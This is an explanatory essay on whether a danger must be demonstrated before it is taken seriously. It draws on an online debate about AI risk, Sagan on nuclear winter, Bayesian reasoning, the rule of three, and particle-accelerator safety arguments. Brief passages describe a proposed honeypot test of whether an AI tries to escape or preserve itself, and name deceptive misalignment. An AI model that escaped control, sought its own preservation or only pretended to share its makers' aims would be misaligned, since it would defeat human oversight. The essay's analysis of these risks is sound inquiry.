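# Must a danger be demonstrated before it is taken seriously? The argument and its problems for new technologies

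## What does the demand for a demonstrated example say, and who makes it?

The demand for demonstration is the claim that a danger deserves no serious concern until a working example of it exists. People make it most often about new technologies, which are too new to have a track record when the warnings come. In recent years they have usually made it about artificial intelligence (AI), but officials and physicists responded to warnings about nuclear war in much the same way in the 1980s.

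A blunt version comes from an online forum thread that opened in May 2017. The users were discussing how to interest AI researchers in existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An anonymous commenter, who claimed to be an AI researcher and to manage a team writing safety-critical software, replied that they had read the arguments and that more prose would not help. What would help was "working code": an evil AI that somebody could have built by accident and that could actually cause a cataclysm. Until then the thing was a unicorn. (Another user pointed out that anyone could have claimed those credentials from such an account, which is true and doesn't affect the argument.)

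The commenter then described a test that would count. It would use one of the general-purpose architectures that researchers were building at the time, rather than an idealised optimiser with infinite computing power. The system would be put in a simulated world that was simple but unlike anything its designers had built its parts to handle. The world would contain honeypots, baits that seem to offer a way out but trap the system without warning if it takes them. Testers would see whether the system tried to escape or to preserve itself at all costs, and would then have to give technical reasons for expecting the same in larger settings. The commenter expected it to do neither, but promised to stay open to a repeatable result. When other users offered examples of small systems that misbehaved, the commenter dismissed them as ordinary bugs.

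Until such a prototype exists, the commenter wrote, designing safeguards is like worrying about aviation safety in the 17th century. Planners then would have designed safety equipment for enormous passenger balloons, and none of it would have been useful on an aeroplane. This comparison supports less than the unicorn one, because aeroplanes were eventually built and did kill people. The planners would have failed because they didn't know what the machine would be like, so the comparison is relevant to when safety work becomes useful, but not to how likely the danger is.

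### The argument in steps

Few people who make the demand spell it out. Written in full it has five steps, and each raises a question of its own.

1. No working example of the danger exists. Is that still true? For AI, what have experimenters shown since 2017?
2. So there is no evidence for the danger. When is the lack of an example evidence of safety, and when would people see no example either way?
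3. So the danger is improbable. What separates demons from other unprecedented dangers, that is, harms of a kind that has never yet occurred? What probability can anyone give to such a harm, and how often have past warnings of this sort come true?
4. So people may ignore it. How probable, and how bad, must a possible harm be before it justifies action?
5. So whoever warns must first produce an example. Who says the burden of proof (the duty to supply evidence, and to lose the dispute without it) falls there? Courts and engineers place it differently in different settings.

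The commenter also had a separate reason for thinking the danger improbable. They argued from experience that engineered things almost never work the first time, and that an AI that kept going wrong would need a human to debug it. They therefore thought a runaway success on the first attempt was about as likely as the Large Hadron Collider making black holes. This argument could be right even if it is wrong to infer "no evidence" from "no example". One user answered that the case for concern does not require success on the first attempt.

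### Risk, uncertainty and prior probability

Suppose someone wants to walk across a frozen pond. If a century of village records shows that one in two thousand crossings ended with a fall through the ice, the walker faces a risk in the narrow sense, which is a possible harm with a known probability. If the pond is a quarry that flooded last summer, there are no records, and the walker faces uncertainty, which is a possible harm with no known probability. The walker will still have some opinion about whether the ice will hold before stepping on it, perhaps from the week's weather. That opinion is a prior probability, which is how likely someone thinks a claim is before considering a given piece of evidence, such as the sound of the ice under a boot.

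Ordinary speech uses "risk" for both cases, and so does the phrase "existential risk", although there is no record of human extinctions to consult. People dispute whether numbers help in such cases; the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the estimates for AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, show that people on both sides also slide between "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential", and they use "existential" only for extinction. That choice matters because people could survive and study an AI catastrophe, but nobody could ever show a doubter an example of human extinction.

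### What would count as an example

Support for a warning comes in grades, and "show me" can refer to any of them. On the flooded quarry they would look like this:

1. An argument alone. The week has been mild, so the ice is probably thin.
2. Parts shown separately. Somebody has drilled here and found four centimetres of ice, and somebody else has seen four centimetres give way under a man on another lake.
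3. The mechanism shown in a test. A sledge with a man's weight of stones on it goes through near the bank.
4. The harm shown in the world. A walker drowns.

The order is not strictly by strength. A walker should worry more about ice measured at four centimetres thick than about a sledge that broke through where the ice was obviously rotten.

The commenter was asking for a test of the mechanism. One user instead replied that all the pieces of the argument existed individually: AI systems act so as to score well on their reward functions, reward functions can fail to capture what the programmer meant, and people may give such systems control over important things. If the pieces existed in combination, this user added, "we'd already be dead". On that view, a doubter ought to say which piece is false or why the pieces don't add up to the danger. The commenter answered that nobody had shown the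 step from buggy software to an adversary that wipes out its makers, which is a serious objection.

*Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), the transcript of a debate speech by a researcher in robust neural networks, makes a similar demand. The speaker appeals to Karl Popper's principle that a scientific theory must be open to refutation by observation, and complains that threats such as deceptive misalignment (an AI that only pretends to share its makers' aims) often cannot be tested. The 2017 commenter, by contrast, insisted that they can be tested cheaply and safely, and that the worriers had no excuse for not doing it. Somebody could meet the demand if the commenter is right, but if the speaker is right nobody could, and the lack of an example would then be very little evidence about whether the danger is real.

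The speaker also names two dangers that meet the standard, climate change and nuclear war, because each has "a proven threat model and clear evidence". Nuclear war is an awkward choice. Its immediate effects are well documented, but the astronomer Carl Sagan had no example of nuclear winter when he warned that smoke from burning cities could chill the whole planet. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, Sagan (1983) reported that some policymakers dismissed the possibility of extinction as alarmist, and that critics rejected such claims as unproved. He granted that the basis was theoretical, since nobody could verify the long-term consequences by experiment, "at least not more than once". The case for nuclear war as an existential risk still has no working example and rests on parts shown separately, which is the kind of support that people worried about AI claimed in 2017. A doubter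 can fairly object that physicists have measured the nuclear parts far better, but a doubter who argues this is judging the quality of the parts and no longer requires a working example.

### Belief, research and restriction

Someone who says "show me an example first" may be advising others not to believe in the danger, not to study it, or not to restrict anything because of it. A person can accept one of these pieces of advice and reject the others.

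Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, made a judgement of the first kind in an April 2024 interview with *El País*, which Swoboda and colleagues quote. She called the claim that AI could escape control and destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", because she does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. She did not ask for a working example, so not every sceptic about AI risk is demanding a demonstration.

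People more often decline to fund research on a danger than say outright that it should not be studied. In *Long-Term Consequences of and Prospects for Recovery from Nuclear War*, Sagan (1986) described an American research programme on nuclear winter that its sponsors had advertised at $50 million over five years but that began at $5.5 million a year. Virtually none of the money went to biology, on the reasoning that researchers had to be "sure" of the physical conditions after a war before studying their effects on living things. Sagan called this a prescription for never studying the biology. He proposed exposing communities of organisms to a range of cold, radiation and poisoned air, so that the biological effects would already be known whichever physical forecast proved right.

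In the same chapter Sagan described people, such as the physicist Edward Teller, who held that policy should ignore nuclear winter as long as its effects were uncertain. (Teller had written in 1947 that it was "not even impossible to imagine" an atomic war endangering human survival.) Sagan complained that military planners were inconsistent, because they prepared for the worst the Soviet Union could do but assumed the best about the climate until somebody demonstrated otherwise.

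Someone can consistently believe in a danger and want it studied while opposing restrictions. A legislator might think a new technology has a one in twenty chance of being disastrous, vote to fund research into the risk, and vote against a ban because it would be expensive and might restrict the wrong thing. In his essay *AI Researchers on AI Risk*, the blogger Scott Alexander joked that sceptics and believers in the AI dispute held roughly this same position, wanting a few bright people to start on the problem without panic or bans, and differed only in which part they said first.

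The 2017 commenter's own position is harder to make consistent. They wanted an experiment, which someone would have to spend time running. But they also described the supply of talent as fixed, so that every capable person who worked on existential risk was a loss to AI itself, and they counted the deaths that the resulting delay would cause.

### The case for asking

Anyone can describe a catastrophe that nobody has ruled out, and a society that prepared for all of them would do little else. The speaker in *Is AI an Existential Risk?* illustrates this with Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is rational because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is so terrible. If people consider only the size of the possible loss, they would also have to prepare for an attack by superintelligent aliens. Demanding an example shortens the list of dangers, and an eloquent advocate can't satisfy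 that demand with argument alone. In the commenter's experience, bad justifications survive internal review, and even convince panels of experts, but then fail when tested in practice.

Precaution can also delay or prevent useful work. The commenter argued that if advanced AI would conquer disease, each day of delay loses the lives it would have saved that day. (Other users replied that far more money goes into advancing AI than into making it safe, so the delay is slight.) The 2024 speaker worries that precaution could stifle progress, as has arguably happened with nuclear energy, and draw regulators away from mass surveillance and disinformation. Swoboda and colleagues lay out the premises of this distraction argument and find its causal claims weak. They think the arrival of ChatGPT explains both the alarm and the rise in generative AI investment, which grew nearly eightfold in a year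 to $25.2 billion. Even a real distraction would only be a reason to ration attention, and would not make the danger less likely.

The speaker also notes that most people don't know how neural networks work, which lets others stir up fear for their own ends or to sell clicks. A repeatable experiment is a good defence against this, because its result doesn't depend on trusting whoever reports it. Suspicion of motives alone is a weaker defence, since people who dismiss a danger can have interests too. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, observes that people who stand to lose money or attention to a safety team have their own reasons to disparage it.

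The demand is most reasonable when a test is cheap and safe, and would probably reveal the danger if it existed.

### Sagan's maxim and Hitchens's razor

The demand is often accompanied by the saying "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence", which Sagan popularised in his 1979 book *Broca's Brain* and in the television series *Cosmos* a year later. It is sound advice about belief, because the lower a claim's prior probability, the more evidence it takes to make the claim credible. But a claim isn't extraordinary merely because the harm it describes is enormous. Enormous harm can follow from ordinary facts, such as the fact that smoke blocks sunlight. The evidence also doesn't have to be a working example, and the maxim doesn't cover what to do while evidence is still coming in.

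Sagan's 1983 article shows how he understood the demand for strong evidence. He began by conceding that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than claims with less at stake. His evidence consisted of calculations covering several dozen war scenarios and a range of values for each uncertain quantity, along with half a dozen confirmatory calculations. He also addressed an apparent counterexample, that hundreds of megatons of nuclear tests in the atmosphere had produced no detectable cooling. He explained that the tests were spread over years and took place over desert, atolls and tundra, where they set no fires. On this basis he called for cutting the world's strategic arsenals to a small percentage of their size.

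The philosopher Huw Price defends what looks like the opposite rule. The more disastrous a possible failure, Price argues, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He applies this to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about AI and existential risk, and objects that the journal had assembled nothing like the expertise needed to be that confident. For a sense of scale he takes commercial aviation, with about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from a technology that might threaten the species. (The figure is only suggestive, because a rate per flight and a single bet on a technology are different kinds of number.)

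As worded, the two positions conflict, because Sagan requires more evidence to take a danger seriously as the stakes rise and Price requires less. Most of the conflict goes away if Sagan means the evidence needed to believe that the catastrophe would happen, and Price means the evidence needed to take care in case it does. Sagan came close to making this distinction himself in 1986, when he borrowed an example from the climate scientist Stephen Schneider. Someone is about to fire a revolver at their own head without knowing how many cartridges it holds, though the number is probably more than zero. They don't have the evidence to say that the next chamber is loaded, but they have enough reason to put the gun down.

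The other saying is Christopher Hitchens's, from his 2007 book *God Is Not Great*: "What can be asserted without evidence can also be dismissed without evidence." He was writing about religion. The saying allows a listener to dismiss a bare assertion without arguing, but not to assert the reverse, because "this technology is safe" is also an assertion and, without evidence, can be dismissed on the same terms. Once the person giving the warning has offered some evidence, even if it only shows parts of the danger separately, the saying no longer applies and the listener has to explain what is wrong with that evidence.

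## When is the lack of any example evidence that something is safe?

The second step of the demand for demonstration goes from "nobody has seen an example" to "there is no evidence of danger". That inference is sometimes good, because a lack of examples counts against a danger to the extent that people would have seen the harm by now if the danger were real. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives exactly how much the lack of examples should lower the probability of danger.

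Suppose a company develops a pesticide, and a toxicologist thinks there is a 10% chance that it damages the livers of farm workers. Let D stand for "the pesticide is dangerous" and N for "nobody has seen any harm so far". Bayes' rule is then:

P(D | N) = P(N | D) × P(D) ÷ [P(N | D) × P(D) + P(N | not D) × P(not D)]

The toxicologist wants P(D | N), the probability that the pesticide is dangerous given that nobody has seen any harm. The prior probability of danger, P(D), is 10%, so P(not D) is 90%. A harmless pesticide harms nobody, so P(N | not D) is 1. The remaining unknown is P(N | D), the probability that nobody would have seen any harm if the pesticide were dangerous.

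If thousands of workers have sprayed the pesticide for years and had regular blood tests that would have revealed a real danger with 99% probability, then P(N | D) is 1%, and the probability of danger is 0.001 ÷ 0.901, or about 0.1%. If the testing was patchier and would have revealed a real danger with only 50% probability, the probability of danger is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5%. If the company hasn't made the pesticide yet, nobody could have seen any harm whether or not it is dangerous, so P(N | D) is 1 and the probability of danger stays at 10%.

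The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here it equals the chance that a real danger would have stayed hidden.

| Chance that a real danger would have shown by now | Likelihood ratio of "no harm seen" | Probability of danger afterwards (prior 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 5.3% |
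| 10% | 0.9 | 9.1% |
| 0% | 1 | 10% |

This table partly supports the doubters. The slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is false whenever somebody has looked where the evidence might have been. In the 50% case, the toxicologist has a 5% chance of seeing harm, which would raise the probability of danger from 10% to 100%, and a 95% chance of seeing none, which would lower it to 5.3%. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes average to the original 10%, so anyone who would treat seeing harm as evidence of danger must, to be consistent, treat seeing none as some evidence of safety.

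But it is easy to overestimate the figure in the first column. Perhaps nobody tested the workers' blood, or the damage takes 20 years to appear, or it needs a dose that nobody has used so far. No walker has ever drowned crossing the flooded quarry in winter, and if no walker has ever tried, that is no reason to step onto the ice. (Failed demon summonings do count against demons, because people really did try.)

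### Two rulers who had never seen ice

In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1689), John Locke told a story about a Dutch ambassador to the King of Siam. The ambassador said that water in his country sometimes grew so hard in cold weather that people walked on it, and that it would bear an elephant. The king answered that he had believed the ambassador's strange stories until then, because he took him for a sober and fair man, "but now I am sure you lie".

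The king had seen a great deal of water, all of it liquid. This was excellent evidence about water in Siam, but he would have seen the same thing whether or not canals freeze in Holland. On that question, his experience had a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not have changed his opinion of Dutch winters.

David Hume's essay "Of Miracles" (1748) has a similar character, an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume wrote that the prince "reasoned justly". *David Hume and Miracles*, a textbook chapter, explains why this is plausible. The prince had no precedent for solid water, but he had plenty for travellers making up wonders to impress him. A lie was therefore the likelier explanation for the reports, even though it was the wrong one.

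Hume added, however, that frost was not contrary to the prince's experience, though it did not conform to it either. He explained the difference in a footnote about the people of Sumatra. They had always seen water flow in their own climate, so a frozen river there would contradict their experience. But they had never seen water in Muscovy in winter, so they could not reasonably be positive about what happened to it there. Hume wrote that putting water in such cold was a new experiment. He still thought they could ask for strong testimony, because analogy would mislead them. Water does not thicken by degrees as the weather cools, so they could not infer from cool days in Sumatra that it would freeze in greater cold.

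According to *The "Indian Prince" in Miracle Arguments of Hume and His Predecessors* (1998), Hume's early critics objected that, on his theory, nobody could ever infer a novel fact, and that a miracle is no more contrary to our experience than ice was to the prince's. The first objection matters more here, because a rule that counted only past instances would have people reject the first report of anything. Hume partly answers it in his footnote, where he tells the Sumatrans to suspend judgement about Muscovy, but he gives them no way to form an opinion.

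A later philosophical objection to Hume is that he wrote as if the only evidence for a generalisation were the instances of it that people have observed. A prince who had never seen or heard of ice could still have had theoretical evidence that water freezes. For example, he might have watched melted butter and candle wax set as they cooled, and wondered whether water would do the same if it got cold enough. This evidence would have been weak, but a theory of heat and molecules would have made it strong. The second grade of support for a warning, in which the parts of the danger have been shown separately, works in the same way.

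People facing a new technology are in the position of the Sumatrans thinking about Muscovy. They are entitled to ask whoever warns them for good evidence, but if they know only how older technologies behaved, they shouldn't be as sure as Locke's king was.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Sometimes there is a record of trials without failure, and we can estimate how much safety it supports. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularised a simple way to do this, the rule of three, in their 1983 medical article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If n trials have passed without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

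If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Any higher failure rate would produce n clean trials in a row less than 5% of the time.

A surgeon who has done a new operation 100 times without a death can claim only that the death rate is below about 3%, which is much weaker than claiming that the operation is safe. Huw Price used a rate of one serious accident in ten million flights as a yardstick for airliners. To show from flights alone that the rate is lower than that, airlines would need about 30 million flights in a row without a serious accident.

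With no trials, n is 0 and the rule gives no bound at all. Whatever p is, the chance of a clean record over zero trials is 1, so the record is compatible even with a technology that fails every time. (Laplace's rule, an older formula, does return a number at zero trials, but the number comes entirely from the assumptions.)

Running trials without a failure is also a poor way to establish safety when a single failure would be catastrophic. To show that an experiment has less than a one in a thousand chance of causing a global catastrophe, researchers would have to run it about 3,000 times without a failure, taking that risk each time.

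The rule of three also assumes that all the trials, including the next one, are of the same kind. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, Hansson (2005) says that engineers can use accident statistics from earlier car models to assess a new model's airbag if the design has hardly changed, but shouldn't if it has changed significantly. Similarly, he says that most types of nuclear reactor in use have never had a serious accident, and that even after many years there have been too few such accidents to estimate their probability.

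Engineers sometimes get around this by testing the parts separately and multiplying their failure probabilities. Hansson imagines an accident that happens only if two safety valves both fail, where experience shows that each has a 1 in 500 chance of failing in a given year. Multiplying gives 1 in 250,000, but this is correct only if the two failures are independent. Bad maintenance or extreme heat from another breakdown could ruin both valves. Years of records from valves at normal temperatures provide little evidence about how either would perform in a fire, just as the space shuttle's earlier flights, all in warmer weather, provided little evidence about the Challenger launch in 1986.

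### Nature's own collisions

Particle accelerators seem at first to be a case where n is 0. Each new machine collides particles at higher energies than any earlier one, and some physicists and members of the public have worried that a collision might create a microscopic black hole that would slowly swallow the Earth. They have also worried about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing strange quarks, which might turn ordinary matter into more strangelets. A third worry was vacuum decay, in which a collision would tip empty space into a lower-energy state and the change would spread at the speed of light.

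There were no examples of any of these, but physicists still looked for a case in which the harm would already have happened if it could happen. They found one in cosmic rays, the fast particles that constantly arrive from space.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), a report that the CERN laboratory commissioned before it switched on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), gives the fullest count of comparable collisions in nature. The LHC was to collide protons at 7 trillion electronvolts per beam. A cosmic-ray proton with about 10¹⁷ electronvolts releases as much usable energy when it hits a stationary proton. Physicists have measured about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ such particles reaching each square centimetre of the ground per second. Over the Earth's surface of about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres and its age of 4.5 billion years, that gives more than 3 × 10²² collisions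 at or above LHC energy. Each of the LHC's two major detectors was to see about 10¹⁷ collisions in its working life, so cosmic rays had already produced about a hundred thousand times as many on Earth alone as the whole LHC programme would.

The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area and has undergone the equivalent of about a billion LHC programmes. The visible universe has undergone about 10³¹, and that number grows by some 3 × 10¹³ every second. By the rule of three, the chance of disaster per programme would be below about 3 in 100,000 based on the Earth's record alone, and below about 3 in a billion based on the Sun's.

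Unlike the quarry walker, we can treat the absence of harm here as evidence of safety, because there were a great many trials, many of them harsher than the experiment people were worried about, and the harm would have been hard to miss. Hansson names novelty as one sign that unknown dangers deserve attention, and cites accelerators as a case where the novelty turned out to be only apparent.

The natural collisions still differed from the planned ones. When a cosmic ray hits something at rest, whatever comes out keeps moving fast. In the LHC, two beams meet head on, so a new heavy particle could come out slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to trap it. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might have passed straight through the planet and left no trace. If so, billions of years of collisions in the atmosphere would not show that slower black holes from the LHC were safe.

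Ellis and colleagues respond by considering charged and neutral black holes separately. Most black holes from such collisions would carry an electric charge, and a charged one would stop inside the Earth or the Sun, whatever its initial speed. The survival of both bodies is therefore evidence against dangerous charged black holes. A neutral one might pass through them, but it would stop inside a much denser body, such as a white dwarf or a neutron star. If only five or six dimensions of space-time (including time) matter at these energies, the black hole would then destroy the star long before the star reached the ages astronomers observe. If seven or more matter, the black hole would grow so slowly that the Earth would last for billions of years. These arguments all assume that the black hole is stable, which Ellis and colleagues think would violate basic principles of physics.

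The safety argument took much more work than observing that nothing had happened so far, and it rested on a much narrower set of observations. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis that criticises CERN's handling of the issue, the detailed calculation behind the argument relied on eight particular white dwarfs. Cosmic rays have struck each of these stars repeatedly for a very long time, so they provide far more than eight trials. The weak point is that physicists may not understand the stars and their surroundings as well as they think. A separate problem is that any safety report may contain a mistake.

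### Why the argument points to the Moon

The Moon is relevant to the discussion of strangelets because heavy nuclei collide on its surface, as they do in the LHC and in an earlier machine in New York, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider. Cosmic rays include many iron nuclei. The atmosphere shields the Earth's surface from them, but the Moon has no atmosphere and a good deal of iron in its surface, so iron has been hitting iron there for billions of years. The safety argument assumed that iron collisions resemble collisions of gold or lead, and that any strangelets would not come out so fast that the lunar soil broke them up. Ellis and colleagues report that later measurements with copper, which is close to iron, supported both assumptions.

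The logical reason would apply even if the Earth had no atmosphere. If a collision had destroyed the Earth, nobody would be here to discuss it, so people on Earth were bound to find that it had survived, however dangerous such collisions are. This is an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises because some outcomes would leave nobody to observe them. *My adventures in demonology*, a blog post about how to treat far-fetched risks, gives this effect as the reason the argument has to point to the Moon or other remote objects.

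*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) challenged the safety arguments of the time on this point. It argued that our survival does not seem to rule out even the hypothesis that disasters typically sterilise a neighbourhood of the cosmos every 10,000 years and that our planet has just been lucky. If that were so, our future would be short. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that the New York collider had by then been running for five years on a safety report with this gap in it.

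Their repair was to use things whose destruction people would have lived to see. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a blob of strange matter in 4.6 billion years. Astronomers have watched planets around other stars pass in front of them, so those planets have not imploded either, and many stars are more than 10 billion years old. (There is a loophole if a collapsing planet would throw out particles that destroy its neighbours too, which is why the distant planets and stars help.)

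None of this applies to vacuum decay. The destruction would travel at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming or see it happen anywhere else. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of the Earth's formation. Suppose that such events destroy any given region of space once every τ years on average. The chance that a region is still intact after t years is then e^(−t/τ). If τ is small, this chance shrinks quickly, and almost all observers would live on planets that formed early, before the destruction reached them. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is late compared with most habitable planets in their model. They concluded with 95% confidence that τ is more than 2.5 billion years, and with 99.9% confidence that it is more than 1.1 billion years.

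To extend this result to accelerators, they used an estimate from the New York collider's safety report that nature would trigger any such disaster at least a thousand times as often as accelerators would. This put the annual risk from accelerators below about one in a trillion.

A reply, *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, identified a flaw in the formation-date argument. If disasters destroy only planets that already exist, then a planet that formed late is as likely to survive the next few billion years as one that formed early, so the Earth's formation date is not evidence of how common disasters are. The inference works only if the disasters also stop new planets from forming. Vacuum decay would do that, but hostile robots colonising space, another item on Tegmark and Bostrom's list, presumably would not, since they would have little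 reason to wait for planets to form. The argument therefore covers much less than the whole list, and evidence about the remaining risks has to come from other planets and stars.

Tegmark and Bostrom also state that their bound does not generally cover disasters that people cause. It covers particle accelerators only because the same collisions occur in nature. It does not cover nuclear war or engineered microbes, which become possible only after someone develops the technology.

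### The anthropic shadow and its critic

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended the worry from the Earth's survival to the whole geological record. They argued that people systematically underestimate the frequency of asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and similar disasters, because a planet with too many of them would have no one left to study the record. In one of their examples, a supervolcano erupts in half of all periods and humanity has a one in ten chance of surviving each eruption. The true probability of an eruption is then 5.5 times the estimate from the record. For events that would certainly kill everyone, they thought people should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

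Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this is a mistake because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and it does not matter in itself that they could not have had different evidence.

Thomas begins with an analogy that makes the shadow look persuasive. Sarah fishes in a pond using a net with six-inch holes and catches only big fish. This tells her almost nothing about small fish, because she couldn't have caught any. Now suppose Sarah also knows that somebody designed the net to catch every fish in that pond. She still couldn't have caught a small fish, but the size of the holes is now good evidence that there aren't any. So how much she learns about small fish doesn't depend only on whether she could have caught one. He compares the existence of people after so many generations to the specially designed net, because people would be unlikely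 to have survived this long if fatal eruptions were common.

The formal argument starts with Jacob, who flips a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads. His dog sometimes barks when it sees heads, but this time it never does. Once Jacob has counted the heads, the dog's silence gives him no further evidence about the coin, since the chance of silence depends only on how many heads there were. Next, Thomas imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth and finds a certain frequency of eruptions, none of them fatal. Eruptions correspond to heads and a fatal eruption to a bark, so Jill should take the observed frequency at face value. She would have existed whatever happened on Earth, so her observations aren't subject to a selection effect. Finally, Jack lives on Earth and has read the same geological record, so he knows everything Jill knows about the eruptions. The only difference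 between them is who they are, and Thomas can't see how that could bear on volcanoes.

Thomas traces the 5.5 to a calculation that starts from a known underlying rate. Someone who knows that eruptions happen in half of all periods on average, and that none has been fatal, should expect the record to show eruptions in only about 1 period in 11. One half is 5.5 times one eleventh. But geologists know the frequency in the record and want the underlying rate. They also know that life has lasted a very long time, which is evidence that the rate is low. This cancels the effect of survivors seeing unusually few eruptions. Thomas compares leaving out the evidence from survival to neglecting a base rate.

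In Bayes' rule, the two sides disagree about P(N | D), where N is "the Earth is still here". Suppose that, if some natural danger were real, only one planet in a million would have survived it. Thomas would set P(N | D) to one in a million, which would cut a prior of 10% to about one in nine million. Someone who reasons as Tegmark and Bostrom do would set it to 1, since anybody who looks will find that their planet has survived, and the prior would stay at 10%. Thomas also redoes the vacuum decay estimate from the fact that no decay has happened in 13.7 billion years. He gets a τ of at least 4.5 billion years at the 95% level, longer than the figure from the formation-date method. This is the rule of three again, since 13.7 divided by 3 is about 4.6.

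Thomas's comparison of Jack with Jill is hard to fault, but his answer for Jill depends on a disputed premise. He assumes that people should match their beliefs to the known chances in ordinary situations, when they already know who they are. Some philosophers instead start from an imaginary state in which a person doesn't yet know which person in the world they are. On some versions of that approach, learning "I am Jill" makes worlds with fewer people in them more probable, which would change her estimate of how often disasters end populations. Thomas acknowledges that his premise is likely to be controversial. If he is right, the Earth's survival is good evidence of safety after all. A safety argument based on the Moon and distant white dwarfs avoids this dispute, since both sides accept evidence that people would have been alive to see whichever way it turned out.

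The dispute also matters less for disasters that most people would survive. If humanity had a nine in ten chance of surviving each eruption, the factor of 5.5 in the example would shrink to less than 1.1, even under the shadow argument. And the dispute makes no difference for a technology that nobody has built and that has no natural counterpart, because Jill, watching from Mars, would have no more of a record to consult than Jack.

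## Why dismiss demons but not every danger without precedent?

Almost everyone ignores the possibility that somebody will summon an army of demons, and they are right to, even though it would be dreadful. People who think a danger can deserve attention before anyone has seen an example of it can't dismiss this one merely because it has never been seen. They need another reason, and it can't be so broad that it also dismisses every danger from new technology.

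Anders Sandberg, then a researcher on existential risk at Oxford, worked through this case in *My adventures in demonology*. He wrote it to prevent misunderstanding after *Wired* magazine cited him as talking about the risk from demon summoning. He wanted to know which step in a careful argument allows people to ignore demons, though he did not think any were coming. The obvious candidates turn out to be weak.

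### From zero to one per cent

A sceptic can dismiss demons by giving them a tiny probability, which Sandberg calls ε (epsilon), small enough that nobody needs to act on it. The probability should not be zero, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by other numbers, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Someone who started at zero would have to go on disbelieving in demons even after seeing them. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the advice to avoid this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

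The sceptic's problem is that many people do believe in demons, and some of them are clever and might know something the sceptic doesn't. Suppose the sceptic starts with a probability of one in a trillion and, out of modesty, moves 1% of the way towards someone who is certain. The new probability is 0.99 × 10⁻¹² + 0.01 × 1, or about 1%. Most people would want to look into a 1% chance of the end of the world. By the same reasoning, they would have to look into one New Age theory and conspiracy theory after another, since these also have sincere believers.

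The sceptic could refuse to change their estimate at all, on the grounds that the believers' chance of being right is itself only ε. Sandberg thinks this is a very bold claim about human beings. People are often wrong, but such certainty that a common belief is wrong seems to require better evidence than a sense that it is silly. The believers' many reports of supernatural signs don't help much either, because the sceptic would expect people to report such signs whether or not the supernatural was real, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. The believers answer that the same is true of the sceptic's evidence.

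Another option is to concede and investigate every danger that has some support, starting with the most probable. Sandberg finds this less burdensome than it sounds in the case of demons, because few if any religious people believe that a summoner could destroy the world. In most religions, God or fate decides when the world ends, and a curious demonologist can't cause it. A sceptic who moves 1% towards these believers' views therefore gives more credence to the existence of demons, but hardly any more to the claim that a summoner could destroy the world. Checking exactly what people believe is useful for other dangers too, since those who seem to support a warning may only believe a related claim.

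But there are so many strange dangers that investigating them separately could use up any amount of effort. Sandberg suggests dealing with them in bulk by working backwards. Investigators would ask what could destroy the world and what would have to happen first, rather than whether some ritual or experiment could start a chain of events that destroys it. If they can show that nothing is likely to bring about those conditions, they can dismiss many stories at once. He admits that this won't cover the most idiosyncratic ones.

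### Explaining the belief away

Emlyn O'Regan, a reader of the post, suggested that belief in demon summoning might come from cognitive biases. This is an error theory, which explains why people hold a belief without assuming that it is true. If it is right, faulty reasoning produced the belief, and the sceptic has no reason to move towards the believers' view. Sandberg compares two people who want to destroy a building, one with a bomb and the other with a curse. We call the police about the first but may just watch the second with amusement, because there is a great deal of evidence that explosives work and none that curses have ever done anything on that scale.

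O'Regan further suggests putting all such ideas in one bundle and giving the whole bundle a probability of ε. This shows a limit of the reply, because somebody has to decide which ideas belong in the bundle. Suppose a sceptic is 99.9% sure that a warning belongs there, but would give it a probability of 10% if it didn't. The warning then has a probability of at least 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, however tiny ε is, so the chance of having misclassified it matters much more than the size of ε.

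Sandberg also doubts that people are good at the sorting. He points out that they often try to debunk a topic in engineering or physics by psychoanalysing it or describing its history, without looking at the content. And if believers can reason badly without noticing, so can the people who diagnose them.

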